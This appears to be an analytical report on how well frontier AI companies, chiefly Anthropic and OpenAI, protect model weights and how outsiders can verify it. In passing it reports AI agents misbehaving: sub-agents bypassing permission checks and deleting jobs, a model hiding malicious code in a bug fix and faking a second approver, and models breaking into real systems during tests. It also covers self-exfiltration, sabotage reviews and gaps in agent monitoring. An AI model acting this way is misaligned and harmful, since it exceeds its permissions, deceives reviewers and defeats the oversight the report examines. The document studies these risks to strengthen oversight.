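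The outside tests are strong evidence about what they tested. If experts make a serious attempt to find a jailbreak and fail, that gives some assurance about misuse, but none about whether they could copy the weights. None of the three sections on security controls includes the result of an outside attempt to steal the weights.

A delay sets a company back, so accepting one shows that the company takes a requirement seriously. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held back full developer access to GPT-5.3-Codex because of its cyber abilities, but that concerned misuse by customers. The pause in August 2026 is more relevant to security because it stopped internal work that no customer would have seen. It shows that some of OpenAI's own work failed its requirements and that the company was willing to enforce them against its researchers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber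 capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown, so the company was following a rule it had written before it knew which model would trigger it.

The pause doesn't show that the requirements were strict enough. OpenAI wrote them, decided when its work met them, and released Astra 27 days after announcing the pause. That is enough time to improve encryption, access rules and network isolation, but not to build the specialised hardware and facilities that RAND's higher levels call for, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said would take years. OpenAI had planned to start on Critical-level protection once its models reached High, so some of this slower work may already have been under way. Any of it left unfinished on 3 September would matter most for the threat from states, which have the means to attempt a theft and an obvious use for a model that finds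 unknown flaws.

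## Why is protection against states no longer a firm condition at Anthropic?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required security that could protect against theft by states before the company trained or released a model that dramatically accelerates AI progress. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that condition. Anthropic still recommends such protection, at roughly RAND's SL4, for the whole industry, but it won't promise to follow that recommendation alone.

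Anthropic dropped its old requirement to pause training if it could not protect a model that needed protection against states, and to delete the weights if no interim measure was good enough. It did not abandon any specific controls, because it had never written the ASL-4 standard that was supposed to provide that protection.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

A table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) pairs each dangerous capability with two sets of measures: those Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and those it thinks every frontier developer should take. Four updates since then have left the recommendations on weight theft unchanged. In version 3.4 they read, in brief:

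| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of outside software and updates |
| Replacing the scarce specialists needed to develop novel weapons of these kinds | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses of the model | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
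| Automating AI research or dramatically accelerating it | "Moonshot" security research; central records of AI development | Security roughly in line with SL4; controls on insiders with the highest access |

SL4 is Anthropic's estimate of the security a developer would need. The recommendation itself is to make a strong argument that stealing the weights would not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For automated research, "anyone" includes groups backed by the most capable states.

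Anthropic also recommends that malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Its ASL-3 protections do not cover these people. The recommendation addresses more than theft, because an insider could also misuse an internal tool that has fewer restrictions than the public product, or secretly modify a model.

Controls on a chief executive are hard to build because the people who run the controls usually work for the chief executive. At Anthropic, the chief executive also gives final approval to the Risk Report that would assess the controls. Effective controls might send access logs directly to the board and give no executive the power to turn off the logging.

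The exemption for rivals bound by a credible safety regime also affects how much security is required, because Anthropic would match its defences to the strongest plausible attackers outside that regime. The idea is that a rival bound by the same rules would handle a stolen model with the same care. That holds only if someone checks the rival's conduct, including its security, since a third party could steal the model from the rival.

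Anthropic has kept the SL4 recommendation but changed the capabilities that trigger it. Version 3.0 kept the earlier research threshold of two years' progress in one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If progress would normally be ninefold in a year, doubling the speed makes it 81-fold. Automation that only offsets a slowdown from other causes does not count, even if progress would be far slower without it. A state might very much want a model that could do this, but the SL4 recommendation for automated research would not yet apply.

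Since May 2026, a model meets the weapons threshold only if it can substitute for rare expertise. Previously, significant help to a moderately resourced team was enough. But the harm requirement is now lower, since the weapon needs the potential to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 rather than damage far beyond it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) considered the substitution of expertise a reasonable main scenario but worried about looking only at that path.

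### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic mainly argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses to build better security while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of AI development. The company that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

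When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic added that it had hoped a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to agree on the risks and act, but this had not happened. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous. Governments had moved slowly and become more concerned with competitiveness, so Anthropic expected to face its most expensive requirements alone. It could have kept a firm condition on paper by defining ASL-4 in a way that made compliance easy, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

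How much one company's security helps depends on whether its rivals have equally dangerous models. For illustration, suppose three developers have such models, and each has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 1%, the overall chance falls only to about 20%, and the benefit is smaller still if the thieves turn to the other two. If that developer alone has the dangerous model, the same improvement cuts the overall chance from 10% to 1%. The collective-action argument is therefore much weaker for a company in the lead.

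Anthropic allows for this in an appendix on competitors. The appendix covers the case where Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model past the automated-research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic promises that it will then require a strong argument that the risk is contained, similar to the one it recommends for the industry, and will delay development and release as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Something close to the old condition therefore still applies while Anthropic believes it has such a lead. Anthropic also promises that if all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, it will match them, delaying if necessary.

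Both promises require strong evidence about companies that keep their work secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information. The promises also don't cover the weapons threshold. Even if Anthropic were far ahead with a model that replaces the world's leading weapons specialists, the appendix wouldn't require it to delay until it had SL4. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, at its own discretion.

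### How far away is SL4?

Anthropic illustrated how hard the higher levels might be by quoting RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. But Anthropic recommends SL4, one level lower, and RAND's statement about SL5 doesn't show that a company can't reach SL4 by itself.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February alongside the new policy, gives a more modest reason for leaving capable states and sophisticated insiders out of its ASL-3 protections. Defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This describes unfinished work but leaves open how much of it is impossible without government help.

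At that time, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make novel weapons and was far from fully automating research. By that assessment, neither of the SL4 recommendations applied, so the company could leave states out of scope and still follow its own advice.

Anthropic published a second Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a detailed reading on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes the report's appendix on weight security. The exclusions had not changed, and Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-day attacks. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' networks, so its claim about them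 is an informed guess, but its admission about its own security is good evidence.

Commercial use makes SL4 particularly difficult, because the protection would have to hold in every cloud that hosts the model. Anthropic offers a government version, Claude Gov, on Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret work, where users need security clearances and accredited networks. So a company can serve a model from networks built for classified information, at least to a restricted group. Running on those networks doesn't put the model at SL4, and attackers could still target the ordinary commercial version of the same base model.

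A model used only inside the company should be easier to protect than a commercial one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appears more powerful than its best released model and that it has no plans to release. thezvi noted that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. A state would have good reason to want Model 2, but Anthropic does not need to put copies on servers for the public, so it could store the model in fewer places and allow much less traffic out.

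Anthropic could have kept a firm SL4 condition for internal models of this kind and made it a recommendation only for commercial ones. It would still have needed years to prepare hardware and facilities, and its researchers would have had to work more slowly. The feasibility argument therefore justifies some delay in reaching SL4, but not fully the decision to drop the condition for every model.

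### Promises and candour

Oliver Habryka, who had questioned the security of Anthropic's cloud hosts, considered the company's earlier security promises unachievable from the start. If he was right, the public lost little from the change in February, because Anthropic would eventually have broken or reinterpreted its promise about states. In its analysis of version 3.0, GovAI thought Anthropic had weakened its commitments on future security, but it preferred candour to promises that a company doesn't keep. An official who relied on the old text might have expected Anthropic to pause when it would not have.

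By contrast, thezvi argues that developers should honour their thresholds even in cases they think shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to excuse it, and an advance commitment guards against this. Thezvi accepts that companies sometimes need to loosen their rules, but wants them to demand much better evidence first and to make some real sacrifices.

Anthropic's experience partly supports thezvi's argument. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic said the old policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards and that it had implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost. A binding condition had therefore worked at that level. SL4 would cost much more, so the same condition might have led to a long pause or a hasty rewrite of the policy instead of better security. Changing the policy before a model reached the threshold was more honest than changing it just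 before a launch. But Anthropic also removed the condition before finding out how much it would have improved security.

### Roadmap goals

Anthropic hopes to recreate some of that pressure with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which it grades its own progress. The goals are not hard commitments, but if Anthropic misses one, it has to discuss the failure in its next Risk Report. It has also said it will strive not to lower a goal merely because it can't meet it.

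The main security goal is "moonshot R&D", meaning research into ambitious and possibly unconventional ways to resist the world's best-resourced attackers. In its policy, Anthropic promises to fund and complete significant projects of this kind. It could keep this promise without making model weights any harder to steal, since a project would still be complete, and perhaps useful, if it only showed that a promising design doesn't work.

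Another goal, "eyes on everything", requires central records of all critical AI development. Anthropic would use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. This goal is the most relevant to the insiders excluded from ASL-3. The two Risk Reports allow only a rough measure of progress, because they describe different samples. In February, for more than 90% of employees, an AI supervisor ran on at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced, and a researcher reviewed about 20 transcripts a week. By the August report, a monitor was sampling 25% of the consequential actions of common coding agents, and researchers reviewed about 50 cases a week. Coverage was only 0.2% for other internal traffic in which models use tools.

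In another incident in the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent followed outdated instructions and started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Someone using such an agent to steal weights would presumably avoid doing anything so noticeable. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the permission bypass, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

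### Weight security in the Risk Reports

Both Risk Reports list the same ten security controls. Three are familiar from the 2025 case for Opus 4: bandwidth limits, approval by a second person, and allowlisting of software. The others are:

- hardware keys for logging in, which resist fake login pages
- a rule that only approved company devices can log in to systems containing weights
- technical barriers to saving weights in storage outside the company's control
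- new authentication every hour for privileged cloud accounts
- separation of more sensitive networks from less sensitive ones
- central monitoring that looks for unusual activity
- rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials.

Anthropic may have tightened each control, but the public can't see any improvement in the list, which hasn't changed. The February report describes the weights as "multi-terabyte", so the bandwidth limits would delay a thief longer than they would with a one-terabyte file, though Anthropic still doesn't publish the rate.

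Anthropic also moved its list of attackers from the policy to the Risk Reports, where it is less binding. The policy requires Anthropic either to keep to the practices a Risk Report describes or to track and report noteworthy changes. Anthropic could therefore stop defending against corporate spies and still comply by reporting the change, though it has also promised to keep its protections at least as robust as before.

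Anthropic now redacts more of what it reports about its security controls. In February, it marked a redaction on one of the ten listed controls, approval by a second person. In August, it redacted caveats on six, and ai.rud.is found no indication of which six. New disclosure rules don't explain the increase, since Anthropic said the February report already met them. Anthropic may have discovered more weaknesses, or it may have written a franker account for the employees who see the full text. Outsiders can't tell how serious the caveats are. One about hardware keys might matter little, but one saying that bandwidth limits miss some routes out of the network could undermine the main barrier to copying the model weights.

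### Will theft become easier?

Anthropic expects weight security to get harder because of its suppliers, its attackers and the value of what it guards. As it adds computing power from more providers, it has more places to defend, and the providers' security is uneven. In November 2025, its deputy security chief said that ASL-3 protections applied in every deployment environment. That can still be true if every provider meets a minimum and some exceed it, but the unevenness is a good reason to publish results for each provider.

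Anthropic also expects attackers to improve faster than defences. The UK AI Security Institute found relevant evidence in July 2026, when it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models with internet access. In ten runs, about 8%, models took unauthorised actions against real targets. Mythos 5, running without its normal safeguards, took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved.

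This attack resembles the way a thief might get around a rule that two people must approve access to weights. But creating a second account on a public site is far easier than taking over a second Anthropic employee's account, which is protected by a hardware key and an approved device. The agent also picked the wrong target. The result shows that a model can plan a deceptive attack with several steps, but not that it could get through a well-defended company network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stressed that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and that the cyber safeguards were off. Someone who stole the weights could also run the model with internet access and without those safeguards.

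Real attacks provide more direct evidence. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) concludes from cases of misuse since December 2025 that AI lets attackers work faster and more broadly with fewer resources. In one case from the report, described by the trade publication CyberScoop, attackers linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters collected more than 2,100 access tokens from over 40 organisations' cloud accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. Hourly authentication and the rejection of unapproved network locations are sensible defences against this kind of attack, provided they have no exceptions. Anthropic detected these cases among users of its own models, so they are better evidence of what is possible than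 of how often it happens.

The growth in skill also affects which attackers ASL-3 covers. Anthropic excludes about ten non-state groups, partly because they can build attacks on zero-days. One AI workflow in the September report produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. If many criminal groups gain this ability, Anthropic will have to either stop attackers it once considered exceptional or exclude more groups. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release and started Project Glasswing to help secure critical software, but each fix helps only after the companies that run the software install it.

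The last reason is a prediction that thieves will have more to gain as developers close off other ways to copy a model. Anthropic has accused seven Chinese labs of distillation since February, which shows strong demand for its models' abilities but is not evidence that anyone has tried to steal the weights. Anthropic says its defences against distillation are "not yet highly robust", and as of July they protected only one model, Claude Fable 5. Rivals have less reason to attempt a theft while distillation remains possible, but the prediction is plausible for later years.

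### The vendor's key

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic says it contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It also says that nobody accessed the weights or exposed customer data.

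The April incident involved misuse of an API key, not theft of model weights, so it doesn't show that the ASL-3 controls on weights failed. A developer can cancel a key but not a stolen copy of the weights. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed to lawmakers a definition of "Critical Safety Incident" that includes taking a model's weights without authorisation.

It does show that a supplier's weakness can expose a model that Anthropic had tried to restrict. From May 2025 until that April, Anthropic's biological classifiers also did not block requests from vendors that supply human feedback, a workforce of roughly 50,000 people. If the stolen key used the same route, its holders could have asked about biological weapons without the classifiers blocking them, and without stealing the weights.

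The two weeks are more informative than the 90 minutes, because Anthropic began responding only when it found out. In two weeks, an intruder could copy about 1.2 terabytes under a limit of 1 megabyte per second, or about 12 terabytes under a limit of 10 megabytes per second. Anthropic presumably watches the systems that store its weights more closely than a vendor's platform, but if an intruder in those systems went unnoticed for as long, the higher limit would let them copy a multi-terabyte model.

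## What have outside reviewers been able to check?

Outside reviewers have examined many parts of AI companies' security, but none appears to have published a finding on whether a criminal gang or an intelligence service could steal a frontier model's weights. Reviewers with the most access usually have to keep their findings private, while those who are free to publish usually see only what the company has released.

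| Reviewer | What they can see | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Certification auditors | Policies, records and samples of working controls | That the company passed |
| Hired testers and design auditors | Live systems or detailed designs | Usually only that the work took place |
| Reviewers of risk reports | Unredacted text, internal documents, answers from staff | A published review of the subjects covered |
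| Critics and raters | Published documents, sometimes conversations with staff | Their full reasoning |

### What a certificate attests

Anthropic and OpenAI both point to SOC 2 and ISO 27001 as evidence of good security. For a SOC 2 report, a company describes one of its systems and the controls that protect it, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on them using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. The full report lists the auditor's tests and any failures, but companies normally show it only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

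An ISO 27001 certificate covers the way a company manages information security. The company has to identify its risks, decide what to do about each, assign responsibility and review the results. It must also justify leaving out any of the standard's 93 reference controls. An accredited body audits the company, checks it again each year and renews the certificate every three years. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a certificate for its commercial service may not cover its research clusters.

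Neither the ISO nor the SOC 2 scheme specifies an attacker the company must be able to stop. An ISO auditor can confirm that the company considered theft by organised criminals and recorded a plan to prevent it, but doesn't have to find out whether the plan would stop ten professionals working for a few months, roughly the attack RAND's SL3 requires a company to withstand. A SOC 2 auditor can confirm that a second person approved access requests, but would not normally test whether someone could have obtained that approval with a plausible lie.

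Auditors also work from samples. Suppose staff made 1,000 requests for access to the weights in a year, and 20 went through without the required second approval. An auditor who checks 25 requests at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the 20. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to check about 140. Small samples are reasonable for judging whether a company generally follows its own rules, but they can miss the one exception a thief may need.

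Certificates are still useful as evidence of basic competence, which is closer to what RAND expects at its lower security levels. A company that can't keep records of who has access to its systems probably can't protect its weights either, and an outside auditor is likely to notice poor records.

### Testers who report to the company

Penetration testers come closer to answering the question, because they try to break in. A good test specifies where the testers start, how long they have and what they must reach. For example, a team that starts with an ordinary employee's laptop and has three months to copy a dummy weights file would provide direct evidence about whether the real weights could be stolen. But the company that pays for the test sets these terms and owns the results. It can exclude its cloud hosts from the test or forbid the testers to deceive staff. Whatever the testers find,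 it can truthfully announce that it uses outside testers.

Design auditors examine a system's plans instead of attacking it, and their findings usually stay private too. Some are public, such as the security firm NCC Group's review of Amazon's Nitro System, which came up in the dispute over cloud providers.

Anthropic has published one result that resembles a penetration test, though of a different control. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 Risk Report describes how a staff member of METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The staff member found several new vulnerabilities in February and March, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time of the report.

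This account shows how long the test lasted and that an outsider found flaws the company had missed, but it gives an intruder little help. Anthropic could use the same form to report attempts to reach the weights.

### METR's reviews

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments with access to material the public can't see. These reviews began with a pilot report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR all the text it had removed from the public version and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

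METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) did the same for Claude Opus 4.6. METR read five redacted passages and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR withdrew or downgraded some objections after hearing Anthropic's private explanations. It also learned that one experiment had methodological problems, which made it slightly more inclined to suspect undetected flaws in others. Both judgments relied on information that was not in the public report.

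Anthropic's second sabotage report, on Opus 4.6, has an appendix on model weight security. METR rated the report's overall conclusions, eight possible routes to sabotage and four supporting claims. None of these is about people stealing the weights. The closest is self-exfiltration, in which the model copies itself out of the company. METR agreed that this adds little risk for Opus 4.6 and found Anthropic's reasoning sufficient. But that reasoning rests partly on the model's apparent lack of dangerous goals and its limited ability to carry out long, hidden plans, neither of which would hinder a human thief.

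The first version of METR's review included one comment on access to the weights. Anthropic had written that it protects the weights from some kinds of insiders, and that it did not expect to give Opus 4.6 more access than a single insider has unless it added further safeguards. METR mostly agreed, but thought the model would probably have many more places to look for a flaw than any one employee. METR dropped the comment after Anthropic revised the report.

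METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is more critical. METR found that the February Risk Report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. For the review, METR saw an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster AI progress, and the questions from a staff survey.

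Anthropic's main evidence was the survey, in which 16 employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", so even if everyone had chosen it, the risk could have been substantial. Five people initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic spoke to them again, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR discovered that one of the five had never directly said so. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

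METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. In a summary of the review, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

METR's review did not cover weight security, which Anthropic had put in a separate appendix, but it did examine one judgment behind the scope of that security. Anthropic left capable states out of scope partly because it judged that Opus 4.6 could neither fully automate research nor help well-resourced groups make novel weapons. METR agreed with the judgment about research but found it poorly supported. It did not review the sections on weapons.

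METR could make up for the report's weak evidence by testing the released model, but outsiders can't test a company's network. Months without a known theft are also weak evidence of security, because a competent thief would try to leave no trace. A reviewer of weight security would therefore depend much more on what the company provides.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside those companies. This shows that rivals will cooperate with the same outside reviewer, but the subject was again misbehaving AI. The independent review that Anthropic said in August it was planning with METR is also about misbehaving AI, specifically incidents where Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. No outside body appears to have published a review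 of the weight-security section of any Anthropic Risk Report.

### When Anthropic has to arrange a review

Anthropic's policy rarely requires an outside review. Version 3.4 requires one only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if it leaves out so much important information that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make that finding.

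The August report might meet the redaction test on weight security, since Anthropic removed caveats on six of its ten listed controls. But according to The Next Web, Anthropic also reported that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, which suggests that the company had not found any model to be highly capable.

This rule is poorly suited to theft. A model well below the research threshold could still help a terrorist group make a known biological weapon, the danger that led Anthropic to adopt ASL-3 security. Anthropic may redact every caveat about the protection of such a model without having to show the text to an outside reviewer. In its analysis of the policy, GovAI called the conditions for review narrow and said Anthropic would effectively be grading its own homework. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review. GovAI replied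 that Anthropic could help create them, for example by committing to work with such organisations.

Since 29 April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a whole Risk Report or of particular sections, so it could ask for a review of the weight-security appendix alone, whatever the model's capabilities. It must also approve the reviewers. It did not request any review of the August report, and thezvi thought it should request one at least for the next report. The trustees receive regular briefings and the underlying report, so they may have felt sufficiently informed, but the public gets no benefit from what they learn privately. A review that the Trust requests can also be private.

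A full review under the policy would give an outsider much better access than the public has. Anthropic would send the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and would ask for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic could redact only what the law required or what it needed to protect its legal rights, so it could not withhold the six caveats just because they were sensitive. The reviewer would assess whether the report's reasoning was sound and whether any redaction mattered to a disagreement with Anthropic.

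Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer would check a document and could expect answers to follow-up questions, but would have no right to inspect a server or try to steal a dummy file. Reviewers must be experts in testing models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, which doesn't qualify them to judge whether a bandwidth limit covers every route out of a network. Anthropic can divide a report among several reviewers by subject, so it could add a security specialist if it interpreted the expertise requirement flexibly.

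### The review by Claude

A Claude model wrote the review that Anthropic included in the August report. The Next Web reports that a copy of Mythos 5 spent 24 minutes on it, with access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. Anthropic asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew.

The resulting review discloses at the start that a Claude model was judging Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. It calls the text candid and largely faithful but makes three criticisms. First, one section was more reassuring than the full record justified. Second, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment, when it could have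 removed only the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said it would have covered the first two in more detail if it had had more time.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these criticisms. An AI reviewer can also search far more internal material in half an hour than a person could read. With suitable access, it might check the claim that a second person approves every request against the code that enforces the rule, or look for exceptions that engineers have discussed but not recorded.

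However, the AI reviewer is not an outside reviewer, because Anthropic trained it, wrote its instructions and decided what it could see. Any bias from training could affect both the reviewer and the models it assesses. A search of documents can't reveal a weakness nobody has written down. The Next Web reports no criticism about weight security. An AI reviewer with access to a company's messages and code is also a security risk, because an attacker who took control of it could use that access to plan a theft.

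### Judgments from public documents

People without inside access have found weaknesses by comparing a company's statements with one another. Greenblatt's and Habryka's criticisms of the ASL-3 standard began this way. ai.rud.is pointed out that, according to the August report, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in a category of traffic where the company monitored only 0.2% of activity.

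thezvi questioned Anthropic's confidence that it would notice a serious problem. During one set of tests, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real systems in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a later review, which it began because of events at OpenAI. thezvi was also unconvinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out. METR had accepted a narrower claim, that this route added little risk for Opus 4.6. The two judgments are compatible because a more capable model might find a way out that Opus 4.6 could not.

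Estimates of a company's current security level require more guesswork. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3. She thought a few very advanced ones might be starting on parts of SL4, while some were much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and had talked with AI companies, so she was better informed than an ordinary reader. But she presented this as her own estimate, did not assign levels to named companies, and gave no method that others could check. The estimate is also more than a year old.

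She also said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, which suggests that some companies were below SL2, since RAND's benchmark for that level rules this out. She mentioned, too, an engineer at Google, a company widely regarded as a leader in security, who had taken more than 500 documents about chip design. Documents are much smaller than a weights file, so bandwidth limits would hardly slow such a theft. The case is therefore better evidence of the danger from insiders than of how easily an insider could take the weights.

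Public scorecards have similar limits. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch have all graded developers largely on what the companies publish or choose to disclose. Reviewers can use this evidence to compare promises, such as whether a company specifies which attackers it intends to stop, but not to establish whether the company stops them. A security score therefore mainly reflects a company's openness and stated intentions, and a developer with a detailed public plan and poor security might score higher than one that has better security but publishes little.

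### Secrecy and verification

Publishing details carries risks besides helping attackers. Anthropic left weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents out of the public report because future models might learn to avoid the monitoring if those details reached search indexes or training data. ai.rud.is called this reasonable, though it leaves another gap in what outsiders can check.

METR's experience also suggests that companies don't always redact text to hide bad news. It found that publishing the five redacted passages in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding of the risk, though the company could have released part of one passage with little downside. No outsider has published a similar judgment about the six redacted caveats on weight security.

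A reviewer can give such a judgment without disclosing the secret information. METR said in its report on the four companies that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. A security assessor could likewise say whether the six caveats changed the conclusion that Anthropic's weights are well protected against criminal groups. After a test attack, the assessor could publish what access the attackers started with, how long they had and whether they reached the weights. If they did, the company could fix the flaw and have it retested before the assessor published the result.

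Assessors with government security clearances could examine material too sensitive for an ordinary contractor, including intelligence about which states are targeting a company. Clearance would make leaks less likely, but it wouldn't ensure that the assessors were independent or competent. An organisation holding reports on several companies' weaknesses would be an attractive target for spies, so it might be safer for assessors to read the most sensitive evidence at the company and take away only their conclusions.

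The public would still have to trust the assessor, so the terms of the work matter. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports under a nondisclosure agreement that let the company redact sensitive information and, during the pilot stage, veto publication. Anthropic requested no redactions in the review of the automated research section, and METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review. METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact information but not veto publication.

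A reviewer who works only from a report can also miss whatever the company has overlooked. The February report, for example, missed the gap in the biological classifiers on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms. The setting that turned off the classifiers' blocking also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. It also concluded that it was more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. Anthropic learned only from an outsider's tip that contractors had misused an API key on the same platforms.

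Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company, might find problems like these sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let such evaluators examine their work. Someone who is there every week can compare a written rule with what staff do and see whether the company closes an exception or keeps extending it. Certification auditors and reviewers of periodic reports have far fewer chances to do this.

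The pledges will improve confidence in weight security only if the evaluators may inspect it and include people with the skills to do so. An evaluator who sees only a model's test results and behaviour would learn almost nothing about theft. To judge the protection of the weights, the evaluators would need to see:

- the full list of exceptions to the controls
- records of who has obtained access to the weights, including staff at cloud providers
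- the unedited findings of penetration testers
- the results of trial thefts using a dummy file.

Outside reviewers could do this work without being able to copy the weights. If they had access to the systems that process weights, they would join the insiders that Anthropic's ASL-3 protections don't cover. They would also need protection from dismissal by the company over an unwelcome finding, and the right to publish their overall verdict without its approval.
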